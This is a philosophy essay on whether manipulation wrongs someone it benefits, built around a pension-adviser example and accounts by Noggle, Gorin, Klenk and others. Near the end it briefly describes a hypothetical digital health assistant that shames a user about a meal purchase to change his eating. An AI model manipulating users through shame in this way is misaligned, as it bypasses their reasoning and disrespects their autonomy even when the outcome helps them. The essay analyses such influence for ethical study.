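# Does manipulation wrong a person when it leaves them better off?

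## The objection and the terms it uses

Manipulation, in the sense that interests moral philosophers, is influencing what another person believes, feels or chooses without giving her good reasons or forcing her. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) dates the word's first recorded English use for the psychological control of other people to 1828, and philosophers began to publish papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Interest grew after 2000, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed steering the public towards better choices through small changes in how institutions present options.

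Saying that someone manipulated a friend is normally a criticism. Yet people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate others, as Noggle observes in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), and much of the wrong that friends and loved ones do to each other is manipulation. Manipulation often harms its target, but sometimes it leaves her better off. Philosophers call this beneficial manipulation, whether or not the manipulator intended the benefit. They call manipulation paternalistic when the manipulator acts for the sake of the target's own good. They disagree about whether he still wrongs her if she ends up better off.

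Suppose Maya pays 3% of her salary into a pension but, by her own goals, ought to be paying 8%. An adviser could get her to make the change in any of four ways. He could show her an accurate projection of her retirement income at each rate, invent a figure for what her colleagues save, stir up guilt about her children far out of proportion to anything she has done, or call her late at night and nag her until she gives in. In each case, Maya ends up paying 8% and is better off.

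Many philosophers would object to everything on that list except the projection. The result is the same in every case, so they cannot be objecting to the result. Their view, called the process objection, is that manipulation wrongs a person by how it influences her, even when the outcome is good for her. Its main rival is an effect criterion, which judges influence by its results, such as how accurate the person's beliefs become, how good her decision is or how well her life goes.

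### The argument in steps

Applied to Maya, the process objection has four premises and a conclusion. Each premise has its opponents.

1. An adviser who gets Maya to 8% by the invented figure, the guilt or the nagging manipulates her, although the change is good for her. *Anyone who defines manipulation as influence against the target's interests denies this.*
2. To manipulate Maya is to bypass or subvert her reasoning about the choice. *Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, denies this, because he thinks that a manipulator can work entirely through good reasons.*
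3. To bypass or subvert Maya's reasoning is to interfere with her autonomy, that is, with her governing of her own life by her own judgment. *The philosopher Sarah Buss denies this, because the target of manipulation still makes her own choice.*
4. To interfere with Maya's autonomy is to wrong her, even if she ends up better off. *Those who apply an effect criterion to the morality of influence deny this.*
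5. So the adviser wrongs Maya, although he leaves her better off.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion but reject the argument for it. Sophie Gibert argues that a manipulator wrongs someone only by infringing some independent right of theirs, and that the damage to the person's reasoning does not explain the wrong. Gibert could agree that the adviser wrongs Maya by inventing a figure, if Maya has a right not to be lied to. Others, following Kant, argue that the manipulator wrongs a person by treating them as a device to operate.

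According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), few philosophers, if any, have defended the effect criterion in the form that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. Most people find it implausible that a helpful manipulator could never do anything even slightly wrong. This is evidence about intuitions, which a defender of the effect criterion may try to explain away.

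### Kinds of influence

Rational persuasion is influence by relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that the person can assess. The honest projection is an example, and it may change Maya's mind completely without any loss of autonomy. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, offers an explanation. A rational persuader changes what Maya would otherwise have decided by giving her a more accurate idea of how to get what she cares about, or by prompting her to examine what she cares about. A manipulator also changes her decision, but the change does not reflect facts and good reasons, so her new decision is less likely to express or achieve her deepest aims. This last step fits Maya badly, since 8% does serve her aims. In her case, Noggle's explanation has to rest on how she reached the decision.

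Coercion works by force or threat. An employer who told Maya to pay 8% or lose her job would coerce her, because no one could reasonably expect her to refuse. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early study of informed consent, describe a case that falls short of coercion. A doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if she does not take a drug. She is not convinced that she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward, but she could have done it. The late-night calls put Maya in much the same position.

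A common slogan defines manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. This definition is too broad. As Cohen points out, people who smile at a clerk or dress up for a job interview influence others without offering reasons, and no one thinks of this as manipulation. A workable definition has to add that people usually find the influence suspect, and even then philosophers dispute where the boundary lies.

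"Manipulation" can also mean rearranging a situation. In Joel Rudinow's example, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man, so he climbs a water tower and makes a scene. The police bring him back, and the clinic takes him in. He deceives the police and leaves the clinic little choice but to admit him. The adviser doesn't restrict Maya's options in this way, since she can still keep paying 3%.

Bypassing someone's reasoning means influencing her without engaging her capacity to reason, while subverting it means engaging that capacity but making it work badly. Complete bypassing is rare outside thought experiments. Gorin retells one by Alfred Mele in which a dean who wants a professor named Beth to be more productive hires psychologists, who brainwash her until she has the values of a devoted scholar. The adviser does nothing so drastic to Maya, so if he damages her reasoning at all, he subverts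 it.

How the adviser subverts Maya's reasoning depends on his method. Gorin includes in the capacity to reason the ability to revise beliefs logically, to weigh options against one's values, to adjust to new information and to act on one's judgment of what there is most reason to do. Disproportionate guilt distorts how Maya weighs her options. Nagging may leave her judgment unchanged but wear down her ability to act on it. The invented figure is harder to classify, because Maya may reason from it without making a mistake. In that case the adviser subverts her reasoning only if its function is to put her in touch with the reasons there really are, and not just to draw the right conclusions from whatever she already believes and wants. The second premise therefore covers even a plain lie only if "subvert" is read broadly.

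People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change in how someone presents options, meant to lead people to better choices. Maya's employer could nudge her by putting all staff on 8% unless they ask for a lower rate. Some nudges merely make information easier to understand. Others work through mental habits whose connection to reasoning is doubtful. For example, there is some evidence that patients more readily choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die.

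Defenders of nudges reply that a surgeon has to give one of those figures first and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, so choosing the arrangement on purpose is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this well with an example. Jones is riding to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people, and he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The example defeats the argument from inevitability, but it leaves open whether any particular nudge is manipulative. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms would make a nudge manipulative.

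### What manipulation is, and why it is wrong

Whether the adviser manipulates Maya is a separate question from whether he wrongs her by doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question (which influences are manipulative) and the evaluation question (when and why manipulation is immoral). The answers constrain each other. If someone counts every influence besides coercion and rational persuasion as manipulation, and thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, they have to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anyone.

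Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, the way murder is defined as wrongful homicide, would not settle both questions at once. A person who sees nothing wrong in the adviser's nagging would stop calling it manipulation, and the disagreement over whether the nagging is wrong would remain. Allen Wood argues for definitions that pick out objective facts about a situation, from which moral argument can then start, and most philosophers in this field share his preference.

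The contrast between process and outcome comes up under both questions but serves a different purpose in each. Cohen raises it under the identification question, asking whether influence is manipulative because of how the influencer proceeds or because of the state of mind he produces. He thinks neither test suffices. If Maya really has neglected her children's future, an adviser who keeps reminding her of it may still be manipulating her, even though the guilt he produces is fitting. Conversely, a teacher may give a beginner a deliberately inaccurate explanation as a step towards understanding without manipulating anyone.

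The process objection belongs under the evaluation question. Those who raise it assume that the adviser manipulates Maya and ask whether her gain removes the wrong. Researchers who study persuasion by generative AI make a related distinction between process harm, which lies in how a person is influenced, and outcome harm, which results from what the person comes to believe or do.

### The interrogator and the bomb

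"Wrong" has several senses, some stronger than others, and a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps distinguish them. Tonya, a captured terrorist, has hidden a bomb in a city and intends to keep its location secret until it explodes. Irving, an FBI interrogator, could manipulate her into revealing where it is.

If manipulation is absolutely wrong, it is wrong on balance whatever the consequences, and Irving must not do it. Few philosophers accept this, just as few accept Kant's view that lying is never permissible. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, something always counts against it, though other reasons may outweigh that. Irving may then manipulate to save the city, but he ought to use an equally effective honest method if one is available. If manipulation is only prima facie wrong, there is a presumption against it that circumstances can cancel. Where they cancel it,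 as they plausibly do with Tonya, nothing counts against the manipulation, and Irving has no moral reason to prefer an equally effective honest method.

Maya's adviser has an honest alternative, because the projection would also have brought her to 8%. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, he does something objectionable when he nags her instead, however much she gains. On the prima facie view, whether he does depends on whether a benefit to the target can cancel the presumption that manipulation is wrong. Tonya's case doesn't help here, because Irving's excuse is the danger she poses to other people, and Maya endangers no one. Defenders of the process objection can accept that Maya's gain may outweigh the wrong, but not that her gain by itself removes it.

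Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two views. She argues that the presumption that manipulation is wrong sometimes lapses, for instance when an athlete misdirects an opponent or a playwright works on the audience's emotions. When the presumption holds, the manipulator does something pro tanto wrong.

Gorin also doubts that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. He imagines a doctor who frames the options so that a severely depressed patient makes a decision that agrees with her considered judgment but that her depression makes difficult. Gorin thinks that the doctor manipulates her and that nothing counts against it, because she is not responding properly to reasons and has good reason to make the decision. The higher contribution is likewise right by Maya's own goals, but nothing impairs her reasoning until the adviser interferes with it.

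In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen raises the same doubt with a more general argument. He claims that manipulation as such is not pro tanto wrong because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Even if he is right, particular acts of manipulation may still be pro tanto wrong because of the methods used. The adviser who invents a figure, for example, deceives Maya, and that counts against him.

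### Senses of autonomy

The third and fourth premises both use the word "autonomy", and the argument is valid only if the word has the same sense in each. The argument does not concern autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity of a rational will to give itself the moral law. Most contemporary philosophers who discuss autonomy mean personal autonomy, a term that also has more than one use.

"Autonomy" often refers to a capacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes this as the ability to reflect critically on one's preferences and ends, identify the commitments that are really one's own, and live by them despite interference. People have this capacity in degrees and may take years to develop it. One invented figure does not deprive Maya of it. So if autonomy means the capacity, a single act of manipulation usually leaves it intact, and the third premise is false of Maya.

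The premise is more plausible if it concerns whether Maya governs herself in this decision. A person can have the capacity for self-government and still make a choice that is not autonomous. Philosophers disagree about what governing oneself in a particular decision requires. Buss holds that reasoning is self-determined if the agent does it herself, however the considerations reached her and whether or not they are true. By that standard, Maya decides for herself when she reasons from the invented figure. Others hold that a choice is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from the process that led to it. Maya probably would feel alienated if she learned that the adviser had made up the figure. It is less clear that she would after the nagging, since she was aware of it all along.

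On a popular account of personal autonomy that goes back to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a smoker who wants to smoke but wishes he didn't lacks autonomy over his smoking to the extent that he cannot bring his habits into line with that wish. Maya resembles the smoker if she spends money that she wishes she wanted to save, and an adviser who nags her into saving 8% brings her conduct closer to what she reflectively wants. Whether he adds to her autonomy depends on whether autonomy requires only that her conduct match her reflective wishes or also that she make it match herself.

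Political philosophers and bioethicists also use "autonomy" for a person's right to determine her own life without interference from authorities or paternalists. She may hold this right because of her potential for autonomous living or her dignity as a person, whether or not she has developed the capacity. The adviser could infringe it in one evening, even if Maya's capacity survives and Buss is correct that the decision is Maya's own. If "autonomy" means this right, the fourth premise is easy to accept, since infringing someone's right wrongs her at least pro tanto. The third premise then needs defending. An accurate projection influences Maya without infringing her right, so a defender of the process objection has to show why a right against interference extends to fabricated figures, inflated guilt and nagging, even though Maya still makes the decision herself.

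## Accounts on which manipulation damages the way a person decides

If manipulation interferes with how a person governs her own life, it should damage something in her, and the philosopher Joseph Raz thought it damaged her way of deciding. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he contrasts it with coercion, which interferes with a person's options. Manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". After hearing the invented figure, Maya can still pay 3% or 8%. On Raz's account, the adviser has damaged the way she reaches her choice of 8%, even though 8% is right for her.

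Raz's remark needs a standard for when a way of deciding has gone wrong, because the honest projection also changes how Maya decides. The remark also fits the nagging badly. Maya can still pay 3%, but only if she puts up with more late-night calls, so the adviser has made one of her options slightly worse, which is what a coercer does on a larger scale. Other philosophers have proposed more definite standards, but they disagree about which of the adviser's methods count as manipulation, and some of their accounts make it surprisingly hard to explain why Maya's gain does not make up for the wrong.

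### The dilemma about bypassing

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this covers only extreme cases, such as the brainwashing of the professor, Beth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that works as well as people imagine, which real ones almost certainly do not. Hypnosis and conditioning would also count if they were as powerful as people believe. The adviser's guilt trip works only because Maya thinks about her children and draws a conclusion about her pension. His nagging works because she weighs a higher contribution and a quiet night against a lower one and another call. Neither bypasses her reason, so on the strict reading neither is manipulation, although guilt trips and nagging are among the first examples most people would give.

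Eric Cave describes a kind of influence that comes close to the strict reading but could happen between friends. He distinguishes a person's concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives that operate unconsciously. Influencing someone by engaging their unconscious motives is what he calls motive manipulation. Gorin retells one of Cave's examples, in which a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play with a friend. On the way he triggers her buried compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play, as he intended.

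Cave thinks motive manipulation is wrong because it violates what he calls Modest Autonomy. As Gorin reads him, a modestly autonomous person has roughly the capacities on Gorin's own list, such as weighing options against her values and acting on her judgment. The friend had decided on the play, and something other than her judgment made her turn back. On this explanation, a good result would make no difference. If the stove had been on, going home would have saved the house, but her judgment would have played no greater part in her decision.

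Nothing the adviser does to Maya is clearly motive manipulation, because she knows she cares about her children and her sleep. The guilt would count only if its strength came from something she was unaware of, such as an old fear of ending up like a spendthrift parent. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works through unconscious motives, so this is no objection to Cave, but the account of motive manipulation does not explain the everyday cases.

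On a looser reading, a manipulator bypasses *rational* deliberation by introducing any non-rational influence into it. This reading covers the guilt trip, and arguably the nagging, but also many influences people don't mind. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking can change a smoker's mind without giving him new information. Asking "How would you feel if he did that to you?" appeals to feeling more than to fact. Cohen's example of dressing up for an interview also counts, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a candidate is like the rest of the year.

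Two repairs are possible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains objections to both. One is to widen the notion of reason so that some emotional appeals count as rational persuasion. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle which emotional appeals are manipulative, which the definition was supposed to do. The other is to treat "manipulation" as a morally neutral word and allow that the well-dressed candidate manipulates her interviewers harmlessly. But this leaves the same question of what makes the adviser's guilt trip worse than the candidate's suit.

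### Influence that the target cannot see

A view between the two readings is that a manipulator bypasses conscious reasoning because the target does not notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, defended an influential version of this view in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. It typically exploits some weakness in how people decide. The definition fits framing effects well, since few patients notice that they are responding to the wording when a surgeon quotes a survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate.

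The hidden-influence account also clearly explains the damage. Many philosophers think that autonomy requires critical reflection on one's own motives, and Maya cannot reflect on an influence that she cannot see, whether it does her good or harm. If she later found out and approved of what the adviser did, she would be making a new decision, and she would still have had no chance to examine the first one properly when she made it.

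It is harder to say what exactly has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, lists three candidates: the outcome the influencer intends, the psychological mechanism, and the way the influence came about. He points out that on the third reading all AI-generated text would be manipulative unless someone declared its origin. In Maya's case the intended outcome is never hidden, because she knows that the adviser wants her to pay more. If the mechanism has to be visible to her, even the honest projection may count as manipulative, since she may have no idea why a line on a graph moves her more than a column of numbers. The falsity of the invented figure is hidden from her, but that makes using it deception, which is objectionable on nearly any account.

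Guilt trips and nagging are a bigger problem because they are hard to miss. Noggle notes in *Manipulative Actions* that a person may be quite aware that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions, and the attempt may still succeed. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides his intentions, even if he does not hide the influence. Radim Bělohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. Gregory Whitfield says that the manipulator uses methods that let him deny what he is up to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good counterexample, a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone and makes no secret of what he wants. A well-meaning adviser has even less to hide, since he wants Maya to pay 8% because it is good for her and would happily tell her so. Accounts based on concealed aims are therefore weakest where the manipulator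 is acting for the target's own good.

### Beliefs, desires and emotions that fall short

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle abandons the idea of bypassing. He pictures the manipulator as operating three "levers" in another person, each with its own ideals: belief, desire and emotion. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the matter at hand. A desire should fit her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and make things stand out in proportion to their relevance. For Noggle, to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals.

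One of his examples concerns a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill's employer may soon lay off many staff. Jack reminds her of this, hoping she will be anxious enough to let him bully her into visiting his family. Everything he tells her may be true, and she knows he is telling her. He manipulates her by focusing her mind on something that has nothing to do with the decision.

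The ideals that count are those the manipulator himself accepts for his target. Noggle gives two reasons. First, this keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a person lies when he asserts what he believes is false, even if it turns out to be true. Second, prohibiting manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell whether they are doing it, and an influencer can be sure only of his own view of what is ideal for someone else. The same method can therefore be innocent or manipulative, depending on whether the influencer means to move his target toward those ideals or away from them. If he describes a famine vividly so that his listener gives it the weight he thinks it deserves, he is doing what Noggle calls non-rational counselling. This avoids the dilemma about bypassing, because appeals to feeling are no longer suspect as such.

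On this account, the invented figure is clearly manipulation, because the adviser tries to give Maya a belief he thinks is false. It would still be manipulation if her colleagues happened to save exactly that much. The guilt trip is manipulation if he knows that the guilt is out of proportion. If he sincerely thinks she has let her children down badly, he is counselling her, even if he is wrong. Noggle accepts this kind of consequence, and says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively, though what he does may be worse.

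The nagging is harder to classify. Noggle might treat it as he treats sulking. In his example, Hansel sulks about where to have dinner, although it is Gretel's turn to choose, so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. Late-night calls could similarly lead Maya to give too much weight to getting off the phone when she is making a decision about her old age. But if she calmly concludes that peace is worth the extra contribution, none of her mental states is faulty. The philosopher Michael Klenk raises this difficulty in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. In his example, a husband tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. He wants her to eat, and he need not be trying to make any of her beliefs, desires or emotions faulty.

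Noggle holds that rational agents as such aim to believe what is true, to reason from what is relevant and to act on their conclusions, and that people's emotions attach them to what they care about. Someone who tries to thwart these aims fails to respect the other person as a rational and moral agent, and so degrades her. The wrong lies in the attempt, so nothing that happens to Maya's pension afterwards can remove it, though something else might outweigh it. In a footnote to *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle considers a paternalistic manipulator who puts someone into a non-ideal state in order to move her on to an ideal one, which may sometimes be the only way to get her there. Whether this is permissible depends, among other things, on how important the final state is and how far the intermediate state falls short.

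The footnote does not help Maya's adviser. The honest projection would have brought her to 8%, so he did not need the detour. The invented figure also never brings her to an ideal state, because she still believes something false about her colleagues even though she ends up paying the right amount.

Gorin objects that Noggle's account overlooks paternalistic manipulation, because a paternalist wants behaviour that meets his own ideals. But Noggle's norms apply to beliefs, desires and emotions, not behaviour. The adviser's plan can work only if Maya believes something false or feels more guilt than she should, so he does try to make her fall short of those norms, even though the contribution he wants is the right one.

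Klenk has a better version of the objection. He describes a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will choose healthy dishes. The manager does not aim to make them choose on poor grounds, and at most accepts this as a side effect. If he manipulates the pupils, then Noggle's definition is too narrow. A defender of Noggle could reply that the manager does not manipulate them, since people dispute whether such nudges are manipulative.

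### Mistakes that lead to the right choice

By 2025 Noggle had extended his view to cover pressure as well as trickery. His Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, while pressure induces an akratic choice, meaning one made against the person's own better judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle also explains the moral status of manipulation by saying that it is bad because mistakes are bad.

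Noggle's account can count the adviser's lie and guilt trip as manipulative even though Maya chooses correctly, because a mistake in the beliefs or emotions leading to her decision is enough. Her false belief about her colleagues and her excessive guilt are both mistakes of this kind, whatever she chooses. If the mistake had to lie in the choice itself, the account would imply that the adviser had not manipulated her.

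This is not enough for the nagging, because there the mistake has to be in the choice itself. If Maya already thinks she ought to pay 8% but keeps putting it off, the nagging cures her akrasia rather than causing it. If she thinks 3% is best and gives in against her judgment, her choice is akratic even though her own goals support it, so on this account the adviser has manipulated her. If she decides that, given the calls, 8% is now the better deal, she makes no mistake. The adviser could behave the same way in all three versions, and it would be odd if he manipulated her in only one. Cohen has separate doubts about whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

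The moral part of the Mistake Account has a more serious problem. If mistakes are bad because they lead to poor decisions, then Maya's false belief is not bad, since she gained from it, and the account no longer implies that the adviser wronged her. Noggle would then be judging the adviser by an effect criterion, namely the quality of her decision. He can avoid this by holding that false beliefs and unfitting emotions are bad in themselves. But Maya's false belief does not seem very bad, and she might have formed it by misreading a staff newsletter, in which case nobody would have wronged her. The adviser's lie differs from the newsletter in that he planted the belief to steer her.

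The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry, that the badness of a mistake may not explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. Noggle's 1996 account handles Maya's case better because it locates the wrong in the adviser's attempt to lead her astray. He could combine the two accounts, using mistakes to identify manipulation and disrespect to explain why it is wrong. Maya's false belief would then show that the adviser manipulated her, and the adviser's disrespect would make the manipulation wrong.

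### Influence that does not track reasons

Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. He favours an objective standard for what counts as faulty deliberation, whereas Noggle's 1996 account relied on the manipulator's opinion. So an adviser who sincerely overestimates Maya's failings as a parent could be manipulating her by Hanna's standard, though not by Noggle's.

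Whether Maya's gain matters on Hanna's account depends on what "for the worse" means. Suppose Maya gives too little thought to her old age, and the inflated guilt happens to correct for this, so she reaches the decision a clear-headed person would have reached. If better deliberation is deliberation more likely to reach the right answer, the adviser has improved hers. To call him a manipulator, Hanna has to judge deliberation by whether Maya gives each consideration its proper weight, which the inflated guilt keeps her from doing even when it helps her.

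Gorin's own proposal, published in 2018 and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. On a natural reading, an influence tracks reasons if it would change when the reasons did. The honest projection does this, because its figures would show if Maya's salary and retirement age made 5% the sensible rate. The other methods do not, because the adviser could invent the same statistic whatever her colleagues really saved, and could make the same late-night calls to someone whose pension was already ample. Even though 8% is right for Maya, these methods fail to track reasons because they would have pushed her just as hard towards a wrong rate.

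Reason-tracking accounts face a complication when the manipulator means well. The adviser chose 8% because it is good for Maya, and he would have lied in favour of 5% if that had been better for her. In a sense, then, his influence tracks the reasons, but the means by which he moves her does not. A reason-tracking account therefore has to be about the means if it is to support the process objection. Massimo Renzo's account, which is otherwise closer to Kant's, includes this feature. He holds that a manipulator may induce someone to fail to do what she has reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason, and the second is what happens to Maya.

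These accounts also depend on which reasons the influence should track. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among others, and suggests that the accounts are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose. The choice matters for Maya if she sincerely believes that 3% is enough. Her objective reasons favour 8%, but the reasons as she sees them favour staying at 3%. An adviser who wears her down until she switches to 8% brings her into line with her objective reasons but out of line with her subjective ones.

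### Manipulation by good reasons

The accounts so far assume that a manipulator makes the target's beliefs, feelings or deliberation worse. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin argues against a central version of this assumption, the claim that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. He looks for a counterexample to each reading of the claim.

Manipulation may not always bypass a person's capacity to reason. For example, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists might quote Scripture to win over religious conservatives. He plausibly manipulates them, yet he depends on their capacity to reason, because they have to infer that he shares their values and treat this as grounds for voting for him.

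Perhaps the manipulator subverts that capacity instead. On one reading, this means actively interfering with it, as officials do when they frighten the public to get a bill passed. But a manipulator may only exploit a flaw that is already there. Gorin imagines a doctor who has decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment that she is demanding. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it. The doctor has used the way people respond to such wording, without putting anything into her head that interferes with her thinking.

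So perhaps a manipulator subverts someone's reasoning whenever he stops it from serving its purpose, which is to help her achieve her own ends. The doctor does that, since his patient wants above all to live longer. Gorin objects to this reading with the case of Jacques, who is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth continuing. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, and Jacques, after reflection, kills himself. James doesn't lie or exploit any bias, and Jacques acts consistently with all his beliefs and values.

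One might answer that Jacques's beliefs about meaning were mistaken, and that the job of reasoning is to lead people to what they really have reason to do. On this wide reading, James does subvert Jacques's reasoning. Claudia Mills holds a similar view, that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. She observes that manipulators care about whether a reason works, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin replies that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better.

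Gorin describes two cases in which he thinks someone manipulates people into doing what they have good reason to do, and they do it for those reasons. In the first, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To gain your trust, he spends the two months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie. In the second, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming but knows she cannot win on it. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the correct ones.

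Noggle's 1996 account handles these cases better than Gorin allows. While the would-be liar is earning your trust, he believes you would be wrong to trust him, since he intends to deceive you. He is trying to lead you astray by his own standards, and the accident that takes him abroad does not change what he attempted. Green, too, wants voters to have a false idea of what she cares about. Bělohrad and Whitfield can make a similar reply, since both manipulators conceal their real aims.

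Klenk answers this kind of reply with the example of a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she does not care about it. Her voters accept good arguments for a true conclusion, so it is unclear which norm they violate. If it is a norm against acting on insincere influence, he argues, the definition comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to violate a norm against being manipulated. But Noggle's norm that beliefs should be true already covers most such voters, since those who think the politician cares about the environment believe something false, however reasonably. Klenk's objection holds only for voters who have no opinion about her sincerity, and it is less obvious that she manipulates them.

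The reply has a drawback. Suppose the adviser shows Maya the honest projection only because he earns a commission on whatever she pays in. She works through the numbers and moves to 8% for the reasons that support it. If she wrongly thinks he has no stake in her decision, he may have manipulated her by encouraging that belief. But her reasoning about her pension is as good as it could be, so if he wrongs her, he does so in some way other than by damaging that reasoning.

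Defenders of the process objection can accept this, because they need the second premise, that the adviser bypasses or subverts Maya's reasoning, to hold only for the methods he uses on her. Gorin's cases show that manipulation need not damage reasoning, but the adviser may still damage Maya's when he lies to her or fills her with guilt. So the objection still stands for those methods, but only as a claim about some manipulation.

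### Not caring whether the target sees the reasons

Klenk draws a bolder conclusion from cases like Gorin's. He thinks philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend to do to their targets. In his view, the mark of manipulation is that the manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this negligence and later indifference. He compares it to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who does not care whether what he says is true.

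A method reveals reasons, in Klenk's sense, if it makes a person more likely to do what reasons support because she recognises those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument. Klenk sets two conditions, and someone who violates either acts manipulatively. The first is that the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the target. The second is that the method he chose would in fact reveal them. Klenk includes the first because of cases like that of the insincere politician, and the second because of an example in which Mr Spock can be influenced only through written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so Klenk thinks the first condition alone would implausibly imply that nobody could manipulate him. But the proofs also satisfy the second condition, so it is not clear how adding it helps.

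Maya's adviser violates the second condition when he invents the figure, since a false statistic does not help her recognise her real reasons for saving. Making her feel guilty probably violates it too. Even if the guilt makes her see that her children's future is a reason to save, he would have used it whether or not it did, which violates the first condition. An adviser who shows her the honest projection because he wants her to understand her position satisfies both conditions. If he shows it only because it closes the deal fastest, he violates the first and so manipulates her, even though the projection is honest.

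Klenk says his account easily explains pressure, but nagging is harder to explain than he suggests. He contrasts manipulators with coercers, who rely on giving their victims good reasons to comply. The late-night calls do this in a small way, by giving Maya a new reason to pay 8%, which is to make the calls stop. If creating a reason counts as revealing one, the nagging may satisfy both conditions. Klenk can avoid this by counting only reasons that exist apart from the pressure, and then the nagging is manipulative after all.

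His second condition also seems too strict. Suppose a conscientious adviser draws a chart so confusing that it reveals nothing to Maya. Read literally, the condition makes the adviser a manipulator, although he is not indifferent.

Klenk considers, but rejects, defining manipulation instead by indifference to the outcome, meaning that the manipulator does not care whether the change he wants is reasonable for the target. A marketer who puts up an accurate poster about a new medicine may not care what becomes of each passer-by, but he manipulates nobody. A person who cares about the outcome but not about the process does seem manipulative, and Maya's adviser is such a person.

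Klenk's example of AI influence has the same structure. A digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him that he should be ashamed of ordering a particular meal. The user might well eat better as a result, but on the indifference account, that would not settle whether the message is manipulative.

Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses his method, so he does not think it always damages the target's autonomy. It often does, because a method chosen only for its effectiveness is less likely to help her understand her situation. He also does not think manipulation is always wrong, but it is wrong when the norms of the situation call for persuasion. Lovers may manipulate each other legitimately, and parents often manipulate small children, though this becomes less acceptable as the children become better able to respond to reasons.

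Clients presumably expect a financial adviser to give them reasons, so on this view he wrongs Maya even though she gains. Whether her gain could remove the wrong depends on the purpose of this norm. If people expect advisers to give reasons because clients should make up their own minds, her gain is irrelevant. If they expect it because clients usually do worse when advisers use other methods, the norm is justified by its results, and Maya did not need its protection.

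## Accounts on which manipulation treats a person as a tool

An adviser who uses whatever method will work on Maya, without caring whether it shows her any reasons, treats her somewhat like a machine. Many philosophers think he wrongs her in this way, because he owes it to her to treat her as someone who can make up her own mind. This kind of account seems well suited to explaining why her gain doesn't excuse him, since a person can also operate a machine for its own good.

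### Reasons as levers

Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". If the honest adviser shows Maya that her savings will run out when she is 79, that fact both supports saving more and tends to make her do so. He relies on its effect only because it supports the conclusion, and he would withdraw the projection if he found a mistake in it, even if it was persuading her to save. A manipulator cares only about the effect, and would show Maya a horoscope if she ignored statistics about her colleagues but believed in horoscopes.

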